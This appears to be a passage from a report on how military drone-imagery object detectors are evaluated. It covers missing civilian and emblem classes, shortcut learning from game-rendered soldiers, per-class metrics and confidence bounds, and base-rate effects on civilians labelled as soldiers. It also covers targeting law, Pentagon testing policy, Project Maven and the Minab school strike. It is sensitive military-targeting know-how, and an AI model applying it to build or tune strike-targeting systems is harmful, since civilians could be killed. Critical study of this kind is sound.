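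None of these studies measures detection of field insignia, so none reports a near-zero result for it. The military datasets described so far have no class for patches, unit markings or protective emblems such as the red cross. A detector could therefore miss every red cross in the test images without lowering its score.

Emblems on vehicles should be easier to detect than patches because they are bigger and have a simple, high-contrast design. A red cross one metre wide on the roof of an ambulance would be 50 pixels wide in the full drone image but only about 8 after the default shrinking, close to the size at which the detector tested on VisDrone found half of all objects. Any detection rate inferred from this comparison is a guess based on size alone, and measuring it would require a test with real emblems, including dirty and partly covered ones.

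Without readable markings, a detector has to tell armies apart by their equipment. Neykov (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Image Augmentation on Object Detection and Classification*, tried this at the Bulgarian Defence Institute with 1,069 pictures of tanks, including closely related models on opposite sides, such as the Russian T-72B4 and the Czech T-72M4. The detector told friend from foe 84.6 per cent of the time, and 79.1 per cent when Neykov added simulated weather effects. Most mistakes came in side views, which can hide the armour blocks and storage boxes that distinguish the variants.

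The exact percentages may be unreliable. Neykov's mAP for the smallest model is 68.2 per cent in the text but 77.4 per cent in the table, and the training times also differ.

### Datasets without civilians

Neykov also notes that the dataset contains no civilian vehicles, so testing on it can't measure how often the detector would mistake one for a tank. Many military datasets have a similar limitation because they leave out civilian people.

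*Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* lists seven classes for KIIT-MiTA, for example, and "soldier" is the only one for people. A detector trained on this dataset can only label a farmer as a soldier or report nothing. If the test images show no civilians, the score is the same either way. If they show a few, labeling them as soldiers slightly lowers precision for the soldier class, but readers can't tell why from the score.

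The pattern is similar in *Military-Labeled CLIP Crops (DVIDS sourced)*, a collection of 4,844 objects cropped from US military photographs for training CLIP models. It contains 3,111 soldiers, 47 cars and no civilians, which is roughly what one would expect from photographs a military takes of its own activities.

Some developers add civilians to their datasets. In *Training YOLO Models for Real-Time Object Detection on UAV*, Solovei (2025) merged open datasets of military vehicles with others showing civilians and civilian vehicles "to address ethical concerns". GewisLab's *AMAD-5*, a copy of a Kaggle dataset of aerial images, has 13,372 labelled civilians and 11,773 labelled soldiers. Its class names match five in the Military Assets Dataset, so the two may share images.

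| Dataset | Labels for people | Separate label for civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Military Assets Dataset | Soldier, camouflaged soldier, civilian | Yes |
| AMAD-5 | Soldier, civilian | Yes |
| KIIT-MiTA | Soldier | No |
| MHCD2022 | Person | No |
| STORE, as scored | Person | No |
| Image set from *AutoDetect* | None | Yes (cars) |
| *Military-Labeled CLIP Crops* | Soldier | No (only "car" and "truck") |

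Only the first two can produce a score for civilians at all.

AMAD-5 shows that civilians need not be a rare class. Photographs of them are easy to get, so scarcity would not explain an AP near zero on a set like this. GewisLab gives no detection results. At least half of the images contain only one labelled object, so those images can't test the harder case of soldiers and civilians in the same frame.

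### Soldiers from a video game

Having both classes isn't enough if the pictures of each come from different places. Shatnawi (2025), in *Military objects in military environments*, describes a dataset of 7,985 images with four classes:

| Class | Images | Labelled objects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 3,000 | 4,990 | Public image collections |
| Drone | 1,359 | 1,296 | Public image collections |
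| People (civilians) | 2,644 | 4,492 | Public image collections |
| Soldier | 982 | 3,240 | *Grand Theft Auto V* |

Open military drone images of soldiers are scarce, so Shatnawi created synthetic ones in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The game's "Director Mode" lets a user dress characters in military gear and control the surroundings. The images of civilians came from existing collections on the website Roboflow.

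A detector could therefore separate the classes without learning anything about soldiers. Game images have artificial textures, unusually clean edges and no real camera noise, and a network can easily detect these differences. The rule "a person in a game image is a soldier, and a person in a photograph is a civilian" would work on nearly every picture in the dataset. The image counts for the four classes add up to the total, which suggests that soldiers and civilians never share an image, so nothing in the training data would contradict the rule.

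The test images wouldn't expose it either, because they come from the same mixture. Suppose a detector follows the rule perfectly and also finds every tank and drone, so it scores 100 per cent on all four classes. A unit then uses it on real drone photographs showing 100 soldiers and 100 civilians, and it labels all 200 as "people". AP for soldiers is now zero, and AP for civilians is about 50 per cent because half of those boxes are wrong. If tanks and drones still score 100 per cent, mAP is about 62.5 per cent.

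*A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, 2026) reports that a YOLOv9 detector trained on the dataset reached 89.6 per cent mAP@0.5. The paper gives no per-class scores, but with only four classes, none can have scored below 58.4 per cent, even if the other three were perfect. The mean therefore doesn't hide a failed class on this test. If the detector does fail on real soldiers, the choice of test images hides that failure.

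Nobody seems to have checked whether the detector uses the shortcut, and it may well have learned something about helmets and rifles too. Shatnawi applied random noise, cropping, rotation and other changes to the images, but these don't remove a difference in style when they affect both kinds of picture. These changes also appear in the description before the division of the dataset. If Shatnawi worked in that order, altered copies of the same picture could be in both the training and test sets.

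The selection of civilians makes the task even easier. Shatnawi picked pictures with varied clothing and crowd sizes but kept civilians "visually distinct from the soldier class". This gives the detector clear training examples, but it excludes civilians who resemble soldiers, such as a farmer in a dark jacket, from both the training and test sets. A good score then shows only that the detector can tell soldiers from civilians who look clearly different.

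Testing whether the detector relies on image style would take little work. The same game could be used to make pictures of civilians in the same landscapes, to see how many the detector labels "soldier". Real photographs of soldiers could then be used to see how many it labels "civilian". Adding both kinds of picture to the training set would make the detector rely less on style. The mixed training sets in TNO's experiment with generated vehicles already had this safeguard, because they included both real and synthetic images of every vehicle type, so style gave no clue to class.

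## Measurements that reveal a failing class

The easiest way to expose a failing class is a table with one row per class. Each row should give the number of test objects, the AP, and the precision and recall at the confidence threshold the system will use in the field. The evaluation plan in *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted reconnaissance robot, includes such results for each class and the counts behind each percentage.

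### A row for every class

*An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) contains most of such a table. Its open-vocabulary detector searched drone footage, filmed from 8 to 10 metres up, for unexploded munitions scattered over an empty runway. The detector had not been trained on any of these munitions and worked from short descriptions and example pictures. The test covered 410 objects in 21 runway layouts, at a confidence threshold of 0.1. The third column below is calculated from the paper's recall figures.

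| Munition | Test objects | Found and labelled correctly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 mm artillery shell | 36 | 10 | 28% | 100% |
| BLU-97 bomblet | 59 | 35 | 59% | 42% |
| Rockeye bomblet | 101 | 68 | 67% | 69% |
| PTAB-2.5KO bomblet | 95 | 68 | 72% | 69% |
| BLU-26 bomblet | 100 | 78 | 78% | 94% |
| BLU-63 bomblet | 19 | 18 | 95% | 90% |
| All | 410 | 277 | 68% | |

The detector correctly labelled only 10 of the 36 artillery shells, but the overall recall of 68 per cent hides this failure. Precision hides it too, because all ten boxes labelled as shells were right, which gives the shell the highest precision of any class in the table.

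Publishing the rows also lets readers check the averages. The study reports unweighted means of 66 per cent for precision and 57 per cent for recall, but the six rows average 77 and 66.5. The printed means match the sum of the six values divided by seven, so the software probably counted an empty seventh class. The study also reports a "weighted AP" of 0.75, which is the average of the precision column weighted by object count, not the area under any curve.

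Recall still doesn't show whether the detector missed an object or mislabelled it. According to Palladino and colleagues, the detector often labelled shells as PTAB-2.5KO or Rockeye bomblets, because the description of a shell (a cylinder or cone, olive green) fits those too. It sometimes drew no box around the small round BLU-26, possibly because the bomblet was close to the colour of the runway. A clearance team would still go to a shell labelled as a bomblet, so the BLU-26, with 78 per cent recall, may be more dangerous to them than the shells, with 28 per cent.

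A detector can also score well on a class overall but fail on its small objects. COCO's evaluation code prints AP for small, medium and large objects, and *PMMA* (2026), which tests detectors on mobility aids, reports these scores along with a confusion matrix for each detector. Oksuz and colleagues list two versions of a detector whose overall APs, 37.2 and 37.8 per cent, hide a trade-off. The second version was 2.1 points better on small objects but 1.1 points worse on large ones. COCO's size scores are means over all classes, however, so a developer who cares about soldiers seen from a drone needs to calculate AP separately for soldiers who appear small in the image.

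Some developers may prefer to report the worst class's score alongside the mean. This shows when a class has scored zero, but chance can easily distort it. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 80 per cent on each of twelve classes, and the test set has ten objects of each. There is a 79 per cent chance that at least one class will score 60 per cent or lower. The class with the lowest score in a table is often just the one with the fewest test objects.

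### How many test objects are enough

If a detector's true recall is r, the chance that it finds all of n independent objects is rⁿ. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

rⁿ = 0.05

When a detector finds ten trenches out of ten, r is 0.74, so it could still miss a quarter of all trenches. To show a recall of at least 95 per cent, it would have to find 59 objects out of 59, or 92 out of 93.

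When the detector finds some objects and misses others, a Wilson interval gives a plausible range for its recall. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for both precision and recall at a fixed threshold. The sample size is the number of reported boxes for precision and the number of real objects for recall. In the runway results, the 95 per cent interval for recall on artillery shells is 16 to 44 per cent. The next-worst class, the BLU-97, has an interval of 47 to 71 per cent, so the shells do seem to be the weakest class. The intervals for the two best classes, 75 to 99 per cent for the BLU-63 and 69 to 85 per cent for the BLU-26, overlap, so their order could be due to chance.

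AP has no such simple formula, so researchers usually estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original images, with repeats allowed, recalculate AP, and do this many times. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the results. The method fails for a perfect score. If the detector found all ten trenches without a false alarm, every redrawn set that contains a trench also scores 100 per cent, and the interval runs from 100 to 100. The exact bound of 74 per cent reflects the uncertainty of a ten-trench sample much better.

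### Frames from one video are not independent

All these formulas assume that each test object is a separate piece of evidence. A tank filmed for two seconds at 25 frames per second gives 50 labelled objects, but a detector that finds the tank in the first frame will probably find it in the other 49.

*Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (Singh, Pietrasik and colleagues, 2019) shows how alike frames from the same video can be. Detectors trained on one frame from each of 402 animal videos reached about 90 per cent precision and recall on other frames from those videos. In another experiment, with whole videos held back for testing, precision and recall were only 35 to 60 per cent.

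The aerial part of the STORE test has 654 frames from 13 videos. Suppose each video followed one vehicle and a detector found it in every frame. Counting frames would put the lower bound on recall at 99.5 per cent, while counting videos would put it at 79 per cent. The correct bound is between the two, because the view changes a little as the drone moves, but it is likely to be much nearer 79 per cent.

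One fix is to count encounters with an object instead of frames that contain it. *Zephyron* does this, so a tank in 50 frames is one test case. Another fix is to keep related images together when bootstrapping. *Geo-vision* (2026), which classifies damage to vehicle parts, samples whole source groups of images in each of its 10,000 draws. A military developer could sample whole videos, or whole sites if several videos come from one place.

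### Training the detector again

A bootstrap interval describes one trained detector. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out that the interval reflects only variation in the test data and assumes that the system tested is exactly the one that will be deployed. Retraining the same design with a different random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the images, which gives a somewhat different detector.

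On small datasets, mAP can vary widely between runs with different seeds. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a vision-language model adapted to images of lacrosse scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2 per cent mAP with three seeds. Across eight datasets, the standard deviation averaged 28 per cent of the mean score. On the much larger VisDrone dataset, three runs in *Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection* (2026) differed by only about 0.2 points.

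Scores for single classes vary more than the mean, because averaging cancels some of the noise. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) describes five training runs of one detector. The class with the fewest test objects (117) was the least stable, and the gap between its best and worst AP was 15.5 per cent of its average AP. Military test sets may have far fewer than 117 trenches. If a new version of a detector scores four points higher on trenches after a single training run, it is unclear whether the new design or the random seed caused the improvement.

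### Which errors cost the most AP

Once a class has a reliably low score, a developer needs to know what is going wrong. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, present a free tool that sorts a detector's mistakes into six types, using IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1:

- Classification: the box is in the right place (IoU of at least 0.5) but has the wrong class.
- Localisation: the class is right but the box is badly placed (IoU between 0.1 and 0.5).
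- Both: the class is wrong and the box is badly placed.
- Duplicate: the box would be correct, but another box has already matched the object.
- Background: the box lies on nothing (IoU of at most 0.1 with every object).
- Missed: the object has no box, and no classification or localisation error accounts for it.

TIDE measures how much each type of error lowers AP by repairing all the errors of that type and recalculating AP. Error counts would be misleading, because a mistake made with high confidence lowers AP more than one made with low confidence. TIDE corrects wrong labels, moves badly placed boxes onto their objects, and deletes duplicates, background boxes and boxes with both the wrong label and the wrong position. It removes missed objects from the total that the detector should have found.

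The worked example with five trenches and six boxes shows why this is useful. Its AP was 43.3 per cent, with wrong boxes at ranks 2, 4 and 5. The same AP could arise in two ways. All three wrong boxes might lie on bushes, and the detector might never have boxed the other two trenches. Alternatively, the boxes at ranks 2 and 4 might touch those two trenches but overlap them too little to count.

| What the wrong boxes are | AP | Gain from fixing localisation | Gain from fixing background | Gain from fixing missed objects |
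|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bushes | 43.3% | 0 | 16.7 | 28.9 |
| Two badly placed boxes, one bush | 43.3% | 53.3 | 2.0 | 0 |

The AP is identical, but a detector with the second pattern has found every trench. It may need better boxes, or the annotators may have divided the trenches differently. The two indistinguishable howitzers described earlier show a third pattern, in which each had an AP of about 25 per cent and correcting the labels would raise both to 100. Classification errors therefore account for all of the roughly 75 points lost.

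The gains don't add up to the missing AP. In the first row, the starting AP of 43.3 plus the gains of 16.7 and 28.9 makes 88.9, although fixing both problems together would bring AP to 100. An older COCO tool avoids this by fixing one error type after another and keeping each repair, but then each gain depends on the order. Deleting the bushes gains 16.7 points if it is done first and 27.8 if it is done after fixing the missed trenches. Bolya and colleagues found the same effect on real detections, where swapping the order drastically changed how serious background errors looked, so they measure each fix from the original detections.

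TIDE can also show when a nearly unchanged score hides a trade-off between types of error. Mask scoring, a modification to one model, raised its AP at an IoU of 0.5 by only 0.2 points. It reduced the AP lost to localisation errors from 9.3 to 7.8 points, but the losses from classification errors, background errors and missed objects all rose slightly.

TIDE's error types describe what is wrong with a detector's output but may not identify the cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) reports that most of TIDE's localisation errors come from the part of the detector that assigns classes, so a developer who responded by improving the box-drawing part could be wasting effort. Bolya and colleagues blamed bad annotations, such as an object nobody had labelled, for 50 of one model's 100 most confident background errors on COCO. TIDE also usually summarises errors by the change in mAP, which dilutes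 the effect on any one class, so a developer worried about trenches has to calculate the change in average precision for trenches alone.

### Localisation-recall-precision error

TIDE explains an AP, but AP still covers every threshold at once. Oksuz and colleagues proposed a replacement that measures performance at one threshold, localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error:

LRP = [ Σ (1 − IoU)/(1 − τ) + FP + FN ] / (TP + FP + FN)

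TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and missed objects. The sum runs over the true positives, and τ is the IoU needed for a match, normally 0.5. Each false positive and each missed object counts as 1. A true positive counts as 0 if its box fits perfectly and nearly 1 if it barely qualifies. A lower error is better, and an error of 100 per cent means that no box matched an object.

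At the default threshold of 0.25, the detector in the trench example reports three boxes. Two are right, with IoUs of 0.82 and 0.71, one is wrong, and three trenches are missing. The correct boxes cost 0.36 and 0.58, so

LRP = (0.36 + 0.58 + 1 + 3) / 6 = 82 per cent

LRP has three components, which are more informative than the total. Here the correct boxes fall short of a perfect IoU by 23.5 per cent on average, 33 per cent of the reported boxes are wrong, and the detector misses 60 per cent of the trenches.

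The components also distinguish detectors A and B from the earlier example, which had the same AP. If all their correct boxes fit perfectly, both also have an LRP error of 50 per cent, but A's comes entirely from missed trenches and B's entirely from false alarms. Oksuz and colleagues found a milder case in two real detectors, ATSS and a version of Faster R-CNN, which both scored 39.4 per cent AP on COCO. ATSS's correct boxes fit more closely, but 30.3 per cent of its boxes were false alarms, compared with 24.2 per cent for Faster R-CNN, and it missed slightly more objects.

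Those figures are for "optimal LRP", the lowest error a detector can reach at any threshold, calculated separately for each class. The threshold that gives this error is a reasonable starting point for use in the field. For about 70 per cent of the rare classes in LVIS, that threshold was zero, meaning the detector did best when it kept every box.

LRP treats a missed object and a false alarm as equally bad, which may be wrong for trenches on a vehicle route. Oksuz and colleagues allow for this with optional weights on each kind of error, but someone has to choose the weights. A threshold picked from a handful of examples will be unreliable. Developers should pick it on validation images, because choosing the best threshold on the test images makes the detector look better than it is.

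### One threshold for all classes

Many systems apply one confidence threshold to every class, and AP doesn't measure the errors this causes. Suppose a test has ten tanks and ten trenches. The detector finds all the tanks with confidences above 0.5. It also finds all the trenches, but with confidences between 0.2 and 0.3, where they alternate with ten bushes labelled "tank". Every correct box outranks every wrong one of the same class, so AP is 100 per cent for both classes and so is mAP. But no single threshold works well for both. At 0.4 the operator sees no trenches, and at 0.2 half the boxes labelled "tank" are bushes.

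Singh and colleagues designed mean recall-precision for this situation while building detectors to warn about moose, bears and other animals at an airport perimeter and beside highways. They averaged precision and recall separately over all classes at each threshold, then took the value where the two averages were equal. In the tank and trench example, that value is about 80 per cent. The problem did appear in their tests, where the best threshold varied widely between animals, much more than the scores did.

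They also calculated the score with all animals treated as one class, because a bus driver needs to know that an animal is on the road more than which animal it is. On unfamiliar videos, this more than doubled YOLO's score. YOLO had linked backgrounds to particular animals, so it labelled a deer as a bear when the scene resembled those in the bear videos. Training on soldiers from a video game might encourage the same kind of shortcut.

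Mean recall-precision dilutes a failing class just as mAP does, but it describes a system somebody could actually run.

Dave, Dollár and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, address the same weakness with pooled AP. The program still matches boxes to objects class by class, but it then ranks the boxes from all classes together by confidence and calculates a single AP. A detector can score 100 per cent only if every correct box outranks every wrong box, whatever their classes. The tank and trench detector scores 88 per cent.

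Pooled AP is higher when confidences are well calibrated, meaning that detections scored 0.3 are correct about 30 per cent of the time in every class. Dave and colleagues calibrated the confidences of each LVIS class on the training images, and pooled AP rose from 27.8 to 29.5 per cent. For rare classes alone, pooled AP fell, from 16.1 to 13.1 with one common method. It rose to 22.2 when they calibrated the same way on the test images, which is not possible in practice. Rare classes evidently need calibration, but the training set has too few examples of them for it.

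Like the count-weighted average, pooled AP gives every object equal weight, so failure on a rare class barely changes it. It should supplement the per-class table rather than replace it.

Dave and colleagues also found that AP on LVIS was less independent across classes than its definition implies. The benchmark kept only the 300 most confident boxes in each image, which often excluded boxes for rare classes. Raising the limit to 5,000 increased AP on rare classes from 12.6 to 19.7 per cent, but on frequent classes only from 28.6 to 30.0. Part of the benefit reported for some training methods came from getting more rare-class boxes within the limit. Equalization loss, for instance, raised overall AP by 1.7 points under the original limit but by only 0.6 when each class had its own limit. On COCO, which has 80 classes, the limit made almost no difference, and it should matter little in a military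 set with a dozen classes unless the images are crowded.

### False alarms per square metre

Precision depends partly on how many real objects the test contains, so it is an awkward guide to workload. For the runway test, the US Office of Naval Research specified three other measures:

- Detection probability: munitions found ÷ munitions present, whichever munition label they got.
- False alarm density: false detections ÷ area searched.
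- Classification probability: munitions labelled correctly ÷ munitions found.

Plotting detection probability against false alarms per unit area at every threshold gives a curve like the ROC curve. It uses area because true negatives can't be counted in object detection. A clearance team can also use the false alarm density to estimate wasted visits. At one false alarm per 500 square metres, the team would visit eight or nine empty spots on each 4,270-square-metre stretch of runway.

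The curve shows whether a design choice that removes false alarms also reduces detections. Palladino and colleagues grouped boxes that seemed to show the same object in neighbouring frames and averaged their scores, which improved the curve slightly. They also tried discarding objects that appeared in only a few frames. This removed some false alarms but lowered the highest detection probability the system could reach, so they left it out.

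Their per-class table probably leaves out the false alarms. Its precision and recall figures imply about 393 predicted boxes for 410 objects, which suggests that it records only the label each real munition received. If so, the detector missed about 17 munitions, found roughly 96 per cent and labelled 70 per cent of those correctly. The precision column would then not count bushes, stones or stains mistaken for munitions.

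The published densities are probably too high. Palladino and colleagues note that the drone passed over the same ground more than once, so one false alarm could count several times. They also give the runway's width as 140 feet but convert it to 35 metres instead of about 43. If the figure in feet is right, the area is about 5,200 square metres and the densities are a further fifth too high. The densities won't hold for rubble or a ploughed field, because a flat, empty runway is about as easy a background as a detector will get.

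Detection probability doesn't distinguish between types of munition, so a single curve for all of them can hide a class that the detector rarely detects. A separate curve for each class would reveal it. Medical researchers already use this kind of plot alongside AP. *Anatomy-aware lymphoma lesion detection in whole-body PET/CT* plots the share of lesions found against false positives per scan, and *Improving the Quantitative Analysis of Breast Microcalcifications* uses false positives per square centimetre.

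### Searching for the conditions that cause failures

All the measurements so far require someone to decide in advance what to count. A detector might find 90 per cent of trucks overall but only 40 per cent of trucks in fog, and a table by class and size would not show the difference. *Zephyron* plans to break results down by site, lighting, object size and occlusion, provided each group has enough independent evidence. That works if the developer has thought of the right conditions and recorded them.

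Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a TNO study, tried to find the conditions automatically. They tested classifiers, which name the object in a cropped image, so the results concern wrong labels and not missed objects. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the test images and record which answers are right.
2. Use CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, such that similar scenes get similar numbers.
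3. Subtract the average for the object's class, so that what remains mostly describes the surroundings.
4. Group the images whose remaining numbers are close together.
5. Show ten images from each group to a language model, GPT-5 mini, and ask what they have in common.

A group with low accuracy then points to a possible weakness, with a description attached.

They first tried it on photographs of 93 dog breeds, where the classifier was 90 per cent accurate. The method found nine groups, including dogs in snow (94 per cent accuracy) and dogs lying on furniture (87 per cent). The worst group, at 71 per cent, contained blurred or low-resolution pictures with cluttered backgrounds. Such pictures are plausibly harder to classify, but the group had only 14 images and four errors, and one such result among nine groups could easily be chance. More than half the images didn't fit into any group.

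The method did better with artificial damage. Alblas and colleagues added snow, rain, motion blur or black areas to the dog pictures, which cut accuracy to 38 per cent. The images fell into three groups that largely matched the type of damage, with snow and rain together, vertical bars mostly on their own, and blur grouped with a single blacked-out area.

The method found little new when applied to military vehicles. One dataset had 289 images of vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The worst group had an accuracy of 44 per cent, against 79 per cent or more for the others, but almost all its images came from one video, on which the classifier was already known to score 45 per cent. The language model described the group as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and didn't mention the obvious problem, poor picture quality. Simply sorting the results by video would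 have given the same information.

Alblas and colleagues then combined these images with photographs of 18 vehicle types from public sources and with crops from STORE, for 2,197 images in all. Most of the 22 resulting groups came from a single dataset, and their descriptions overlapped heavily ("low resolution", "small", "occluded"). Alblas and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data included too few military vehicles and that the vehicles' surroundings varied too little to be separated from the vehicles. Subtracting the average for each video might help. They conclude that, for now, the method might speed up a human inspector's work but can't replace it.

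According to *VISLIX* (2025), methods for finding failures in classifiers suit detectors poorly, because a classifier uses the whole image while a detector mainly uses the area around each object. *GH-ESD* (2025), from Apple, uses a language model to propose reasons for failure, then tests each one statistically against the errors on individual objects. That test matters because a search through enough groups will always turn up one that looks bad by chance.

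### Ranking detectors with a mean and a minimum

A buyer comparing five detectors may find them impossible to rank from these measurements. Twelve classes with six error types each give 72 numbers per detector, and different detectors will do best on different ones. Oksuz and colleagues similarly complain that diagnostic tools such as TIDE explain errors but don't provide a single value for performance. Researchers also need a common score, or every developer will quote whichever score suits them.

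The buyer can still rank detectors by mAP while setting a minimum for each class that matters most, and rejecting any detector that falls below a minimum, however high its mAP. Suppose the buyer requires a recall of at least 85 per cent on civilians at the working threshold. Detector X has an mAP of 80 per cent and finds 57 of 60 civilians in separate scenes, a recall of 95 per cent. Detector Y has an mAP of 83 per cent but finds only 42 of the 60, a recall of 70 per cent. Y ranks higher on mAP, but the buyer rejects it because its recall on civilians is below the minimum.

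The minimum should apply to the lower bound, not to the observed score. X passes, because 57 out of 60 gives a lower bound of about 88 per cent. A third detector that found ten civilians out of ten would fail, because its lower bound would be 74 per cent. It may well be the best of the three, but its developer would have to test it on more civilians to show that.

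## What a failing class means for decisions about targets

A minimum recall for civilians is worth setting because people use a detector's boxes to decide what to attack. Analysts look for possible targets among the boxes and estimate who else is nearby, and a commander then decides whether to strike. An error on one class can mislead both the analysts and the commander in several ways.

### How an error reaches the commander

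Suppose a drone films a military truck with several people around it, some of them civilians.

- If the detector misses a civilian, no box appears on the display. An analyst who counts boxes will underestimate how many people a strike on the truck would kill.
- If the detector labels a civilian "soldier", that person appears as a candidate target.
- If the detector misses the red cross on the truck's roof, the truck looks like any other military truck. A missed sleeve patch can likewise make an allied soldier look like an enemy.

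A careful reviewer can correct the label on a civilian the detector has misclassified, because there is a box to check, but when the detector misses a civilian or an emblem, nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

### Soldiers among many civilians

How many mislabelled civilians reach the reviewer depends on how many civilians are in the area. Suppose a detector finds a share r of soldiers and labels a share f of civilians "soldier". With S soldiers and C civilians in view,

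precision for "soldier" = (r × S) / (r × S + f × C)

The table uses r = 90 per cent, f = 2 per cent and 100 soldiers.

| Civilians in view | Soldiers labelled "soldier" | Civilians labelled "soldier" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 2 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 90 | 200 | 31% |

The detector is the same in every row. In a town with 10,000 civilians, more than two-thirds of the people it marks as soldiers are civilians. AP for soldiers would also fall, from about 88 to 28 per cent if the mistakes were spread evenly through the ranking.

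An accurate per-class table can therefore still mislead. AMAD-5, the aerial dataset with labelled civilians, has 1.1 civilians for every soldier, so precision measured on it would be close to the first row. Developers can correct for this by using the formula with r and f from the confusion matrix and the expected numbers of soldiers and civilians. The correction assumes that r and f stay the same in the new place, but they may change if the local farmers wear dark jackets and carry tools.

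To reach 90 per cent precision among 10,000 civilians, a detector could mislabel no more than ten of them, or 0.1 per cent. To show a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would have to test the detector on about 3,000 independently sampled civilians without an error.

Human review helps, but perhaps less than hoped. If a reviewer rejects 90 per cent of the 200 mislabelled civilians and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the 90 soldiers, 81 soldiers and 20 civilians remain, so about one in five approved targets is a civilian. The real proportion could be higher, because a civilian whom the detector mislabels for looking like a soldier may look like one to the reviewer too.

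### What the law of war requires

Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, a duty set out in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 50 adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and Article 57 requires constant care and all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it has corresponding duties of precaution under customary law, according to *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an April 2026 article in the online national security law journal Just Security.

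An ordinary detector does not apply the rule that a person must be presumed a civilian in case of doubt. If it scores someone 0.41 for "soldier" and 0.39 for "civilian", it labels them a soldier. A developer could make the software withhold the label "soldier" unless its score leads by a wide margin, but the detector would then miss more soldiers.

These duties fall on the people who plan and order attacks. The law sets no minimum recall or precision for the software they use.

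### Rules on testing

The main US policy on testing is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It dates from 2012 and was last updated in 2023. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the directive sets requirements for testing and evaluation, and requires that humans be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

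The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. That deadline passed in early September 2026, and no new version appears to be public. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego asked in June whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm during development and testing. The House version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to target selection and mission planning, which an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change".

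In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A developer could hardly meet that standard without knowing how a detector performs on civilians, but the position does not prescribe a test.

Several bills in the US Senate come closer. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them:

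- Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence. That could expose the fall in precision from 98 to 31 per cent, provided the testers count civilians labelled as soldiers.
- Senator Elissa Slotkin's would allow waivers of its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate is no higher than a trained human operator's. A single error rate can hide a failing class just as a mean can.
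- The Senate's defence bill adopts Slotkin's ban but drops the waiver, and presumably the comparison with humans too. It would require realistic testing and a review of the risk to "nontargets".

Neither these texts nor any other public rule appears to require results for each class. The article on emblems says the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers. It proposes pass/fail tests that check that an algorithm does not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. These tests would amount to a per-class minimum, though passing would mean little if they contained only a few emblems.

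### Published figures on Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses computer vision to find objects in drone and satellite images. Its detections feed into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines many sources of data and helps staff manage targets.

A Bloomberg article made the usually quoted accuracy figures public in February 2024. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the article's opening, which describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. The software identified a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

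According to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time in early tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. (Some accounts apply the first two figures to objects in general.) The figures don't cover civilians. They also don't include a false alarm rate, so we can't work out what share of the objects Maven labelled as tanks were tanks. Detectors have improved a great deal since those tests, and Maven may now be much better.

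No newer figures seem to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's vision models, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven's achievements include improving the models to "meet or exceed" human performance, but it gives no number. Meanwhile, MeriTalk reported that Maven's active users had passed 20,000, four times as many as in March 2024.

NGA has also begun to accredit AI models, using formal criteria and a standard model card, which describes a model and its performance. According to MeriTalk, the agency had accredited two models, one of them from Maven. Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models* quotes NGA's director as saying that the scheme evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of development and test procedures. The model cards may well contain per-class results, but outsiders can't check.

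### The school strike in Minab

Debate over AI targeting intensified in 2026 because of the US war with Iran. On the first day of the war, 28 February, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports, citing senior officials, that the United States had used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in the campaign. Many people therefore suspected that AI had caused the strike.

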